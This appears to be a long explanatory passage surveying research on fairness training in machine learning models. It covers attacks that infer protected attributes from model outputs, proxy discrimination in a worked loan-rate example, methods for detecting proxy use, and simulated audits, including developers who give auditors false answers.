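An attacker who sees only a yes or a no has four possible rules for guessing sex. Two guess the same sex for everyone and score 50%. The others are "yes means man" and "yes means woman". The lender in the loan table approves 80% of men and 40% of women, so "yes means man" is right for 80% of the men and 60% of the women, an average of 70%. The formula gives the same figure, (1 + 0.4) / 2. If the gap is zero, no rule beats 50%.

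Scores are harder to protect, because the whole distribution of scores, not just the average, has to be the same in both groups. In the earlier example of four men and four women, the predicted probabilities averaged 0.5 in each group, but no man shared a score with a woman. An attacker who had learned the pattern could therefore tell from each score whether the person was a man or a woman.

Aalmoes and his co-authors tested the limit on census, criminal justice, medical and face data. They trained small neural networks without Z as an input, first normally and then with either exponentiated gradient, the reweighting method from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, or adversarial debiasing with an adversary that receives only the outputs. Against the normally trained networks, their attack on scores reached a balanced accuracy of between 57% and 79%. After fairness training, the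 attacks' balanced accuracy fell to about 50%, even when the attacker's own data came from a different US state than the model's. Exponentiated gradient also reduced accuracy on the main task, by 15% on the census data and 5% on the medical data.

Older attacks guessed a group whenever their classifier gave it a probability above 50%, which works badly when one group is much larger. On the census data, such an attack scored 50% for race, and moving the cutoff raised the score to 61%. An auditor using the older attack would have wrongly concluded that the model did not leak information about race.

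Equalised odds gives weaker protection than demographic parity. A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds, but its predictions match the true outcomes, which can differ between groups. In the criminal justice data, the reoffending rates of men and women differ by 27 percentage points, so an attacker who saw only a perfect predictor's outputs could infer sex with a balanced accuracy of 63.5%. Aalmoes and colleagues proved that equalised odds reduces the attack to guessing only if outcomes are unrelated to the protected attribute or to the model's predictions.

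An earlier study, *DIKAIOS* by Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), was less reassuring. They trained models with the same two fairness methods on five datasets and varied the minority's share of the data. The attack's success varied widely with that share, but no trend held across the datasets. Their explanation, that skewed data leaves the groups' predictions distinguishable, is a conjecture.

The fairness standard may matter too. In *DIKAIOS* a model counted as fair once a ratio between the groups passed 80%. Approval rates of 100% and 80% would meet that standard, and under the formula an attack could then reach 60%. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) adds that attacks succeed more often where the attribute correlates strongly with the model's output. This correlation can be strong among men and weak among women in the same data, so a single average can hide a group that is much more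 exposed.

These limits don't cover anything else the model's owner publishes. *SoK* describes experiments in which attackers inferred race or sex from explanations of a model's predictions, even though the model had never received the attribute. Across four datasets and four types of model, the explanations alone revealed more than the predictions did.

### An attacker with both models

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, attacked more than 400 models that they had trained on three face datasets, with and without fairness training. To make the original models unfair, they chose training photos so that one group outnumbered the other nine to one. Their main fairness method was fair mixup, which interpolates between examples or modifies their features to make representations more neutral. They also tried resampling, reweighting, adversarial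 training and fairness constraints.

The figures below are the accuracy of attacks on gender, in percent. The test photos were balanced, so guessing scores 50.

| What the attacker reads | CelebA, smiling | UTKFace, race | FairFace, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, original model | 56.5 | 66.0 | 51.9 |
| Scores, fair model | 47.5 | 57.0 | 49.6 |
| Scores, both models | 75.2 | 77.3 | 53.4 |
| Representation, original model | 83.4 | 84.5 | 68.3 |
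| Representation, fair model | 82.9 | 84.1 | 67.8 |
| Representations, both models | 87.6 | 85.9 | 73.6 |

In four further combinations of task and attribute, attacks on scores again lost more after fairness training than attacks on representations did. The losses were 2.3 to 9.3 points for scores and 0.4 to 1.3 points for representations. Tian and colleagues conclude that fairness training removes sensitive information from the features, but a loss of half a point from 83.4% leaves nearly all of it there. The small fall is probably real, since it appeared in all seven combinations. It is evidence that this method did not add information about gender to that layer, but only weak evidence that it removed much.

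The attack on both models works because fairness training shifts the groups' scores differently. In these experiments it tended to lower the majority's scores and raise the minority's. Suppose the original model gives two men 0.8 and 0.6, and two women 0.6 and 0.4. Fairness training then takes 0.1 from each man and adds 0.1 to each woman:

| Person | Original score | Fair score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
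| First man | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Second man | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| First woman | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Second woman | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

The fair scores alone don't reveal anyone's sex, since each sex has one 0.7 and one 0.5. The original scores reveal the sex of two people, but not of the two who scored 0.6. The change from each person's original score to their fair score reveals the sex of all four.

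Real shifts are much noisier than this, but the idea fits the work of Lohaus and colleagues, who imitated penalized networks by using a correction for inferred sex. If fairness training adds such a correction, subtracting the original score from the new one leaves roughly the correction, which is the network's own guess about the person's sex. This link between the two studies is a conjecture. Tian and his co-authors measured the shifts but did not explain why fairness training produces them.

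Their experiments also lack a control that would show how much of the gain comes from fairness training. They didn't test an attacker with two ordinary models trained from different random starts, who would also have two scores for each photo and could learn more from them than from one. Some of their own results suggest that this control matters. When the majority made up 95% of the CelebA training photos, fairness training cut the gap in equalised odds from 31.0 to 9.2 points, and the attack on both models' scores reached 79.4%. At 70%, there was little unfairness to correct and the gap fell only from 4.8 to 2.7 points, but the attack still reached 75.3%. Either the method shifts the groups' scores even when it hardly changes the gap, or much of the attack's success has another source.

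An attacker could get both sets of scores without breaking into anything. A customer of an online prediction service could record its scores before and after an update, or report a bias and wait for the company to fix it. The simplest defence is to keep the original model's scores private, but an auditor needs that model for comparison. Another defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any one person's record. With a strong setting, the attack on both models' scores fell from 75.2% to 57.3% on CelebA, but the noise also made the classifiers less accurate.

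### Rebuilding the training column from a promise of fairness

*Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) studies a different task, in which an attacker tries to infer the sex or race of everyone in the training data. The attacker already has all their other details, their true outcomes and the model's decisions about them. A public statement that the model is fair helps the attacker infer the missing attribute.

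The attacker first uses a classifier trained on data from similar people to guess everyone's Z, and notes how confident each guess is. Then a solver changes the guesses as little as possible until the model's decisions meet the stated fairness constraint. The solver penalizes changes to confident guesses more than changes to doubtful ones.

Here is an invented case with eight training records. The lender has announced that its model approved the same share of men and women.

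| Record | Decision | Attacker's guess | Confidence | True sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | man | 90% | man |
| 2 | approve | man | 80% | man |
| 3 | approve | man | 55% | woman |
| 4 | approve | woman | 90% | woman |
| 5 | refuse | man | 70% | man |
| 6 | refuse | man | 80% | man |
| 7 | refuse | woman | 90% | woman |
| 8 | refuse | woman | 80% | woman |

If the guesses were right, the model would have approved three of five men and one of three women, which contradicts the announcement. Relabeling record 1, 2 or 3 as a woman, or record 7 or 8 as a man, would resolve the contradiction. The attacker is least sure about record 3, so they relabel it, which corrects their only mistake. If they had been least sure about record 8, the same procedure would have added a second mistake. The correction helps on average only if less confident guesses are wrong more often than confident ones.

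In this example the model approves exactly half of each sex, so its decisions alone reveal nothing about anyone's sex. This agrees with the limit Aalmoes and his co-authors proved, which applies to guessing one person's protected attribute from the model's decision about that person. But the reconstruction combines the decisions about everyone with other details about them and a fact about the whole group.

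On real data the gains were modest. Ferry and colleagues used three census datasets and repeated each experiment 100 times. With exponentiated gradient, the correction raised the share of correct guesses by up to 6 percentage points, and tighter fairness constraints gave larger gains. They also tried Fairlearn's group-specific cutoffs. For demographic parity, those results were as follows (in percent, for an attacker whose first guess made no use of the model):

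| Dataset and attribute | First guess | After correction | After correction with an estimated constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| Public health coverage, age group | 86.1 | 87.4 | 87.3 |
| Income in Texas, race | 69.0 | 75.6 | 74.3 |

Most of the accuracy in the first column comes from proxies in the records, and an attacker could achieve it even if the lender had never trained a model. Adding the model's decisions to the first guess made little difference on two of the datasets. Knowing the model's fairness guarantee helped more, because the attacker could use it to interpret those decisions. A constraint on true-positive rates alone gave gains of half a point or less, since it doesn't apply to people with a negative outcome.

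Aalmoes and colleagues object that a company is unlikely to reveal how it trained its model. Ferry and colleagues partly addressed this problem by having the attacker measure several fairness gaps on a separate sample and assume that the model satisfied the criterion with the smallest gap. This worked nearly as well as knowing the actual criterion. It seems a much stronger assumption that the attacker knows every column in the training data except the protected attribute. Ferry and colleagues also argue that differential privacy can't stop the correction, because the correction relies on a statistic about the group and not on the trace left by any one record.

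They describe fair models as intrinsically containing information about Z. That is true of the model's decisions combined with the promise of fairness, but the attack doesn't use the weights. It would work equally well on a model that made the same decisions but had no trace of sex in its representation.

Attackers sometimes want to infer the makeup of the training data rather than one person's attribute. Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, trained each model on one group, then trained it further on the other group with a penalty for unequal error rates. On census records split by sex, the difference in accuracy that would reveal the original group fell from 14.3 to 2.5 percentage points. On the criminal justice data, it rose from 2.0 to 3.4. The extra training also showed each model a group it had never seen, which could narrow the difference by itself.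 Naidu expects equal error rates to also hinder attackers who read the weights, but hasn't tested or proved this.

Fairness training can also change how easily an attacker can tell whether a person's record was in the training data. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) found no uniform increase in this risk; the effect depended on the type of model, the size of the subgroup and the fairness method.

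### How leakage can fall in one test and rise in another

Most of these results don't conflict with the probes that recovered more after fairness training, because the attacks use the model's outputs and the probes use its internal representations. A network can make its decisions reveal less about sex by using sex internally, as the penalized face networks appear to do. The outputs should therefore reveal less whether the network discarded the attribute or used it internally, so an auditor can't tell which happened from an output attack.

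The results for representations are harder to reconcile. These are the closest comparisons, with the accuracy of recovering Z in percent:

| Study and data | Fairness method | What the attacker or probe reads | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lohaus and colleagues, CelebA, sex | Squared gap penalty | Last layer before the output | about 90 → 98 |
| Shkabrii and colleagues, UTKFace, race | HSIC penalty | Last layer before the output | 69.4 → 64.8 |
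| Tian and colleagues, CelebA, gender | Fair mixup | Last convolutional layer | 83.4 → 82.9 |

The fairness method is the best-supported explanation for the differing results. When Shkabrii and colleagues held the data fixed, a linear probe's accuracy still rose under some methods but not others. The squared gap penalty doesn't prevent the network from separating the sexes, whereas fair mixup is meant to make the representation more neutral.

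The choice of layer may matter as much. Tian and colleagues' network has three convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, and their attack uses the output of the convolutional layers, which passes through two more hidden layers before the network's output. Lohaus and colleagues probed the layer directly before the output, where a linear correction for sex would have to be readable. Fair mixup might have made gender easier to read in the later layers of Tian and colleagues' network without their attack detecting it. Their figures neither confirm this nor rule it out.

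The type of attacker is another possible explanation. Lohaus and colleagues used a linear probe. If training mostly rearranged information in their networks, as it seems to have done on the Adult data, a more flexible attacker would have found a much smaller rise.

The data and fairness goals also differ. Lohaus and colleagues aimed for demographic parity, and their clearest result is for "attractive", where the labels themselves favor women. Tian and colleagues judged their models mainly by equalized odds and created the unfairness themselves by leaving out most of one group's photos. Another guess is that a network might correct a shortage of examples by learning better features for the smaller group, without a group-specific adjustment.

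To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the same network on the same photos with each method, at several strengths, and run linear and neural probes on every layer. In the same experiment, they could add the control missing from the two-model attack by training two ordinary networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

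## A loan-rate model and the need for a comparison model

Probes and inference attacks test what someone can learn about Z from a model. They don't measure how much Z, or a stand-in for it, changes the model's answers, and neither does an outcome gap. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) illustrates the difference with a linear model of loan interest rates.

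Some clerks at an imaginary bank charge non-White applicants more. Their rates follow this formula:

*rate = b − x₁ − z*

Here *b* is a base rate, *x*₁ is the applicant's relative salary, and *z* is positive for White applicants and negative for everyone else. The bank trains a model on these rates without giving it *z*, because the law forbids using race. The model does receive *x*₂, which is higher for postcodes in wealthier areas. Salary is unrelated to race and postcode in this example, but *x*₂ and *z* have a positive correlation, *r*. With both variables on the same scale, least-squares training produces:

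*rate = b − x₁ − r·x₂*

The clerks ignored postcodes. The model uses them because they are the only remaining feature that helps it reproduce rates based on race.

Suppose the base rate is 10%, *z* and *x*₂ are each either 1 or −1, and half the applicants are White. If 80% of White applicants and 20% of the others live in wealthier postcodes, *r* is 0.6. People with an average salary then get these rates:

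| Applicant | Clerks' rate | Model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| White, wealthier postcode | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| White, poorer postcode | 9.0% | 10.6% |
| Non-White, wealthier postcode | 11.0% | 9.4% |
| Non-White, poorer postcode | 11.0% | 10.6% |

The gap between the groups' average rates has fallen from 2 percentage points to 0.72, but the effect of postcode has risen from zero to 1.2 points. An auditor who measured only the gap would correctly report an improvement. However, a White applicant in a poorer area now pays 1.6 points more than before, because most of her neighbors are not White.

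### Influence before and after

Grabowicz and his co-authors measure influence with the marginal direct effect. They change one feature, draw the other features at random from the whole population, and average the change in the output. For race, this is:

*effect of changing z to z′ = average over X of [y(X, z′) − y(X, z)]*

In the clerks' formula, changing *z* from −1 to 1 lowers the rate by 2 points, and the same change in *x*₂ has no effect. In the model, changing *z* has no effect, and changing *x*₂ from −1 to 1 lowers the rate by 1.2 points.

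Their other measure is SHAP, which takes the difference between one person's score and the average score and divides that difference among the features. A feature's share is the average change in the score when its real value replaces a random one. The average is taken over all possible sets of other features whose real values are already in place.

They use these measures to define induced discrimination, which occurs when a decision process free of discrimination turns into one in which a feature associated with Z has a different influence. Direct discrimination is an unfair influence of Z itself, and indirect discrimination works through a feature whose relationship with Z is unfair. Which relationships count as fair is a legal question. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women applied more often to departments that admitted fewer people, and the admissions process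 was judged legal.

The definition involves two processes, so nobody can apply it to a single model. A second bank's clerks might never consider race but adjust their rates for local house prices, which affect what the bank can recover if a borrower defaults. If they charged *b* − *x*₁ − 0.6*x*₂, a model trained on their records would have the same weights as the first bank's model. The postcode would have the same influence in both models, but only in the first would it have gained that influence by replacing race. An auditor needs the clerks' original formula, or a good model of it, to tell the two cases apart.

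The choice of original process also matters, because the first bank's clerks discriminated. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, a companion paper by Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019), therefore measures each model's error against the rate fair clerks would have charged, *b* − *x*₁. In the numerical example, the average squared error is 1 for a model that copies the clerks and 0.36 for the model without race, which still discriminates to some extent through the postcode.

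Both papers propose removing the rest by training the model with *z*, so that no other feature has to stand in for it, and then averaging the model's predictions over the possible values of *z*. In the example, *z* averages zero, so the result is *b* − *x*₁, with no error. The companion paper proves that this works when discrimination adds a fixed amount for each group. A salary that already reflects discrimination needs a separate correction first.

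The companion paper also tests the idea on CelebA photos, where the correct hair colors are known. The researchers changed half of the blond men's training labels to "not blond", then trained networks to recognize blond hair. An ordinary network learned to use features such as face shape as a proxy for gender, and did especially badly on blond men. Another network trained on photos with colored marks in the corners that showed the person's gender. When the researchers averaged its predictions over the male and female marks, its errors came close to those of a network trained on the correct labels. Lenders don't have correct labels for their own records, so they can't run this check on them.

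### What fairness methods do to feature influence

Grabowicz and colleagues used logistic regression to test fairness methods from all three stages of development. Reweighing gives records different weights before training. The reductions method from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* applies a fairness constraint during training. Calibrated equalised odds adjusts scores by group after training while keeping them meaningful as probabilities.

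In one set of artificial data, the outcome depended only on *x*₂, which had a correlation of 0.5 with Z. The other feature, *x*₁, was irrelevant. As the researchers raised *x*₁'s correlation with Z from 0 towards 1, the widely used reductions method gave it more and more influence. The same effect appeared in the two-weight hiring example. Reweighing and calibrated equalised odds didn't rely on *x*₁ as a proxy because they used Z directly. Grabowicz and his co-authors call this reverse discrimination, since the original outcomes hadn't depended on Z.

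In a second set, the outcome depended on both features and on Z. As the correlation between *x*₁, a relevant feature, and Z grew, the reductions method with a demographic-parity constraint reduced the influence of *x*₁, and accuracy fell. Reweighing and calibrated equalised odds kept both features' influence stable, again by using Z. A fairness constraint can therefore raise or lower a proxy's influence, depending on what determined the training outcomes.

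On real data about reoffending, credit and income, most of the fairness methods produced smaller outcome gaps than the averaging method. But they either used the protected attribute directly or changed the influence of at least one of the two features most correlated with it.

Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, measured the size of such changes in more complex models. They applied the reductions method with equalised odds across race to three prediction tasks, then ranked the features by average SHAP value before and after. They compared rankings rather than raw values, consistent with the warning in *An ExplainableFair Framework for Prediction of Substance Use Disorder Treatment Completion* (2024) that total SHAP scores from different models are not comparable. The table shows the correlation between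 the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Urinary infection in children (7 features) | Reoffending (9 features) | Major bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The rankings barely changed for the logistic regressions and changed most for the neural networks. The bleeding models had little unfairness to correct, which may explain why their rankings were so stable. For the infection network, the correlation was 0.57 among Black children and 0.75 among the others, so the fairness method seems to have changed how the model makes predictions for Black children more than for the others.

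That network is a poor example, though, because it detected 53% of infections before the fairness method and only 1.5% afterwards. The second ranking therefore describes a model that classifies almost everyone as uninfected.

The study's significance test is also easy to misread. Anderson and Visweswaran report that two rankings "differ significantly" when they can't rule out a correlation of zero, which depends heavily on the number of features. A correlation of 0.86 counted as a significant difference with seven features, but a correlation of 0.76 did not with 210 features. They also don't report how much retraining the same network from a different random start changes the rankings, so some of the changes in the neural networks' rankings might have occurred without any fairness method.

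*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a demographic-parity constraint. The constraint usually spread influence over more features and occasionally turned a feature's contribution negative. The researchers in these studies could measure a change only because they had trained both versions of each model.

### Why weights don't reveal their own history

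The two banks reached the same weights by different routes, and some algebra shows that this can happen with a fairness penalty too. Take a model that predicts a number, such as an interest rate, for equally many men and women. It trains on the average squared error plus λ times the squared gap between the groups' average predictions. Let *D* be the gap that remains when training ends, men's average minus women's. At that point the slopes of the total loss are zero, and the equations are identical to those for ordinary training on these labels:

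*for a man: new label = old label − 2λD*

*for a woman: new label = old label + 2λD*

If λ is 1 and the remaining gap is 0.05 percentage points, the labels shift by 0.1 points. A bank that penalized the gap could therefore have the same weights as a bank that used no penalty but whose past rates were 0.1 points lower for men and 0.1 points higher for women. For a linear model with no redundant features, both banks must end up with these weights. For a neural network, training can stop at these weights in both cases, but another run may stop elsewhere.

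The equivalence can also help the developer. If past decisions were biased, a fairness constraint can recover the model that ordinary training would have produced from unbiased ones. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves this, under certain conditions, for an equal-opportunity constraint and one kind of biased labeling, which demographic parity and equalised odds don't correct. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) treats the recorded labels as a biased version of unknown correct ones and compensates by weighting the training examples. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) describes a proof that training on data reweighted in this way is equivalent to training on the unknown correct labels. An auditor who finds a pattern in the weights therefore can't tell whether the developer added a correction for Z or the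 labels never needed one.

Research on machine unlearning, which aims to remove a person's data from a trained model, has run into the same problem. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that two datasets with no records in common can lead to the same weights, so the weights can't prove which data the developer used. The paper concludes that an auditor has to examine the training procedure. An auditor can repeat the training steps using a log of the data and saved weights from each stage, but even a valid log shows only that the developer could have trained the model this way.

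Faking such a history is hard in practice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites evidence that exact matches are unrealistic given the limited precision of real computers, and its own analysis finds that suitable substitute data are rare. But even when the developer is honest, an auditor who has only the weights may be unable to tell which history produced them, because two ordinary histories can both fit.

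### Tests at each level of access

An auditor who can't get a comparison model can still run several useful tests. The table lists them roughly in order of the access they require.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap Z | Queries to a model that takes Z as an input | The decision depends directly on Z |
| Vary a proxy | Queries and realistic applications | The decision depends on the proxy, for whatever reason |
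| Fit a separate group classifier | Queries, plus similar records with labels for Z and the task | A rule based on inferred group reproduces the decisions |
| Train a probe | Activations and people whose Z is known | Z is decodable |
| Compare with a saved earlier model | Both models and the same test records | Decisions changed between versions |
| Retrain with λ = 0 | Training data, code and computing power | The fairness method changed the decisions, if repeated runs agree |

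Swapping Z is the easiest test, but it would find nothing on the loan model, which doesn't take race as an input. Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020), in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, use a refined version that measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in Z. After adversarial training, one of their networks still had a cluster of people whose scores were very sensitive to Z. The researchers point out that their method misses any influence that passes through correlated features.

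A swap can also give different results for two rules that treat every real person identically. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems*, prove that such pairs exist whenever real-world constraints make some feature a proxy. Their German credit data, for example, contain no single women who wanted a car loan. Suppose one lender approves single people who want a car loan, and another approves only single men who want one. The two lenders make the same decisions about everyone in the data, but a swap flags only the second.

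Varying the postcode, a proxy for race, would reveal its 1.2-point effect in the loan model. The auditor has to choose which proxies to vary and should avoid combinations that don't occur in real life. The result is the same for both banks, so it can't show that the postcode replaced race.

A separate group classifier gives more specific evidence, as in the inferred-group swap test on face classifiers. But if the group classifier is poor, the auditor may miss real influence.

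A saved earlier model may be the most practical comparison. If a bank adds a fairness penalty to an existing model, it already has a version trained without it. But banks often update the training data, features and cutoff at the same time, and any of these could explain a changed decision. The auditor should ask for a list of everything that changed, and ideally for a version that differs only in the penalty.

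Retraining with λ = 0 removes most of these doubts. The auditor keeps the records, features and training program the same and changes only the penalty. The auditor still has to decide whether to keep the learning rate and length of training, which the developer may have tuned to suit the penalty. Keeping those settings isolates the effect of λ, while tuning them again gives a better idea of the model the developer would have used without the penalty.

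### Random variation and individual claims

Retraining a network can change individual decisions even when λ stays the same. Ngong and her co-authors compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on income and reoffending data. The two versions gave different predictions for 16% to 34% of people, depending on the dataset and type of network. To test their sensitivity measure, the researchers labeled these differences "unfair", though they call this a crude approximation. They don't report how often two ordinary networks would differ, so their results don't show how much of the difference comes from the fairness method rather than random variation, which also changed some answers in the face experiments.

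Repeated runs make it fairly easy to support claims about a whole population, but claims about one person are harder. If the average outcome gap is 10 points without the penalty and 3 points with it, and each figure varies by less than a point between seeds, the penalty almost certainly reduced the gap. Now suppose an auditor trains five models with the penalty and five without, then checks 1,000 borderline applicants for whom each model's decision is effectively a coin flip. By chance, about two of them will be approved by all five models of one kind and by none of the other, so a perfect split is not strong evidence that the penalty changed a particular applicant's result.

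An auditor who wants to explain one applicant's rejection should therefore choose that applicant before looking at the results, or train many more models. Even then, the results can only show whether the training method makes rejection more likely. They can't establish that the model in use would have approved the applicant if it had been trained without the penalty, because training with λ = 0 can produce different models.

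Logistic regression avoids most of this problem because, with the same data and settings, it normally reaches the same weights from any starting point. A different sample of past applicants would still change the weights, so a comparison on one dataset doesn't show what the method does in general.

### Finding proxy use without retraining

In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) look for proxies inside a single finished model. They treat the model as a program and search its intermediate steps for results that are closely associated with Z and also influence the output. Their example is a retailer that infers from purchases which customers are pregnant and sends them ads for baby products. To hide this, it sends the same ads to other customers who seldom look at ads. Pregnant customers are then no more likely than others to receive the ads, so an outcome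 test does not detect the proxy, even though the program still contains the step that infers pregnancy.

The search gives each step two scores between 0 and 1. The association score measures how well the step's result and Z predict each other. The influence score is the chance that the output changes if the step's result is replaced with that of another randomly chosen person. In the loan example, the postcode scores 0.16 for association. It scores 0.5 for influence because a random replacement has a different postcode value half the time.

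Datta and colleagues tried the method on a decision tree that predicted income from census data, with marital status as the protected attribute. The tree didn't receive marital status, but it relied on a "relationship" column that contained almost the same information. When they deleted that column and retrained the tree, it used a different proxy, which combined age (31 or younger), sex and a limit on capital losses. Deleting features one at a time can therefore create new proxies that are harder to notice. Their repair method instead replaces the step that acts as a proxy with a constant and leaves most of the tree unchanged.

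A person still has to decide whether a proxy is acceptable. In a model that predicted school grades, the search found that short study time was a proxy for alcohol use. Datta and colleagues considered this appropriate because study time is relevant to grades. On the loan model, the search would flag the postcode at both banks, and the auditor would have to judge whether lenders may use it.

The method has important technical limits:

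- It examines single steps, so it can miss many weak proxies that have a large effect together.
- The number of combinations to check in a logistic regression grows exponentially with the number of features, and deep networks are too large for the search.
- The auditor needs the full model, a representative dataset with Z, and a developer who isn't trying to evade detection.

More fundamentally, the result depends on how the developer writes the program. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on what a model computes can satisfy four reasonable requirements for proxy use. In the face networks, for example, a search could in principle find the separate estimate of sex before merging, but no single step computes it afterwards.

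Sonna and Grastien use logic to look for proxies. For each decision, they find a minimal set of facts about the person that guarantees the same decision. If everyone in the real population who fits those facts is the same sex, the explanation counts as a sign of proxy discrimination, even though it never mentions sex. In one example, an applicant's approval depends on facts including his marital status and the purpose of his loan, a combination found only among men. The method can explain individual decisions, but the researchers have demonstrated it only on a small example with yes-or-no features. It also relies on correct background knowledge, and the rule that only men have this combination would be false if even one woman with it applied.

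### Estimating the comparison model

Influence functions take a different approach and estimate how the weights would change if the training changed slightly. Near the end of training, the loss is roughly bowl-shaped. Adding a small term tilts the bowl and moves its lowest point:

*change in weights ≈ −(curvature)⁻¹ × slope of the added term*

Researchers typically use this formula to estimate the effect of removing one training record. It can also estimate the effect of removing a fairness penalty by treating −λ × gap as the added term.

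In a model with one weight, *w*, a task loss of (1 − *w*)² and a squared gap of *w*², ordinary training gives a weight of 1, and training with the penalty gives 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 0.1, the weight is 0.91, and the formula gives an estimate of 0.99 for the weight without the penalty, close to the true value of 1. At λ = 3, the weight is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.44, which is far too low. The formula assumes a small change, so it is least accurate for the strong penalties that an auditor is most likely to care about.

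Large networks add other problems. The curvature is a table with a row and a column for every weight, so a network with 25 million weights would need more than 600 trillion entries, and software has to approximate it. Developers also often stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, and in directions where the loss is almost flat, a small error in the curvature can produce a huge error in the estimate. The formula describes a solution near the existing one, but retraining may end somewhere else. Using the formula takes less computing time than retraining, but the auditor still needs the training records, including Z.

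With those records, the auditor can also run a check that takes less computation. Ordinary training ends where the slope of the task loss is zero, while training with a penalty ends where the slopes of the task loss and the weighted penalty cancel. In the one-weight model at λ = 3, the task loss has a slope of −1.5 and the squared gap has a slope of 0.5. These cancel only if the squared gap is multiplied by 3, so the auditor could recover λ exactly. In a real network, early stopping and other training penalties also leave nonzero slopes, so a nonzero slope alone doesn't prove that the developer used a fairness penalty. The auditor can use the check to distinguish training histories that can't be told apart from the weights alone, but only if the developer hands over the records it really used.

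## Simulated audits with different levels of access

An auditor who can't retrain a model can still measure how unequal its decisions are. Goyal and colleagues tested how much access this takes by building small models with known outcome gaps and simulating auditors with different resources. Making more queries improved the auditors' estimates far more than seeing the hidden layers did. But auditors who saw only decisions couldn't detect when the simulated developer gave false answers.

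### Estimating the gap

The experiment used 1,650 classifiers, each trained on 5,000 invented people with four numerical features and a protected attribute Z. Every classifier received Z as an input. The training loss included the squared-gap penalty, with strength λ between −0.8 and 0.8. Negative values rewarded the gap, which gave the auditors a wide range of gaps to estimate.

Each simulated auditor is itself a neural network. It receives a set of queried people with the model's responses, half of them from each group, and returns an estimate of the gap. (Goyal and colleagues call it a probe, but it doesn't predict Z from a representation.) The auditing networks learned from 1,155 classifiers with known gaps, and 253 others served as the test. Three resources varied:

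| Resource | Smallest amount | Largest amount |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes-or-no decisions | Decisions, scores and all three hidden layers |
| Queries | 4 people | 100 people |
| Computing capacity | About 500 weights in the auditing network | About 200,000 weights |

The error is the average difference between the estimated gap and the true one. For auditing networks with at least 10,000 weights, more queries cut the error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Access to the scores and hidden layers cut it by only 1 to 3 points. The plotted results are the best of 64 runs at each setting, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

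Queries matter so much because their number limits how precisely the auditor can estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates. If both rates are near 50% and the auditor subtracts one observed rate from the other, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√*n* for *n* people, half from each group. That is 50 percentage points for 4 people, 10 points for 100 and 1 point for 10,000. The error comes from which people the auditor happened to query. Hidden activations describe those same people in more detail, so they help only if the auditor can use them to predict the model's answers for everyone else.

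Larger auditing networks also reduced the error, by 0.02 to 0.10, but this probably has more to do with how the simulation was set up than with real audits. Someone who has the decisions and the group labels can calculate the gap by subtracting one approval rate from the other, without training anything. The simulated auditors had to learn this calculation from examples. With 100 queries, the main version of the experiment gave them 5,450 numbers at once, and the smallest networks had only one neuron in each hidden layer. The simulated auditors also had more than a thousand similar models with known gaps to learn from, which a real auditor doesn't have.

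Each classifier was trained on its own simulated population, but the auditors measured every gap on one separate population. A fairness penalty acts on the gap in the training data, so even a large λ doesn't guarantee a small gap among the people an auditor tests the model on.

The experiment supports measuring outcome gaps through queries alone, but it doesn't show whether an auditor can measure hidden use of Z, because the auditors estimated the gap in decisions and not the influence of Z on them. Z was also an input, so the first hidden layer could contain information about it without any fairness training. The small benefit of seeing that layer is therefore weak evidence about group-blind models. Goyal and colleagues left the study of access to weights and training data for later work, although an auditor needs the data to train a comparison model.

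Their method could be extended to that problem. Researchers would train pairs of group-blind classifiers, one with the penalty and one without, and ask the auditors to estimate how many decisions the penalty changed. Giving some auditors the weights or training data as well would show how much each helps in measuring influence.

### When the developer gives false answers

Fairwashing means presenting misleading evidence so that an unfair model looks fair. The lender in the loan table could refuse H and I but tell an auditor that it approves them. This would raise the women's reported approval rate from 40% to 80%, the same as the men's. With a single input, the auditor might notice that H and E have identical records but different answers, but with dozens of inputs, each false answer could look plausible.

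For their second task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 new classifiers without a fairness term. The simulated developer answered half of the queries honestly. For the rest, it ran the model on a similar person who received the opposite decision with about the same confidence, and reported the result as the queried person's. The auditor had to tell the false responses from the honest ones.

Auditors who saw only decisions had an AUC of about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of how many queries they made or how large their networks were. Averaged over the other settings, also seeing the score raised the AUC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05. With all of this access, the average AUC was still only about 0.69, though that average includes auditors who made very few queries.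 Querying more people helped up to about 100 per model, and larger auditing networks seldom helped.

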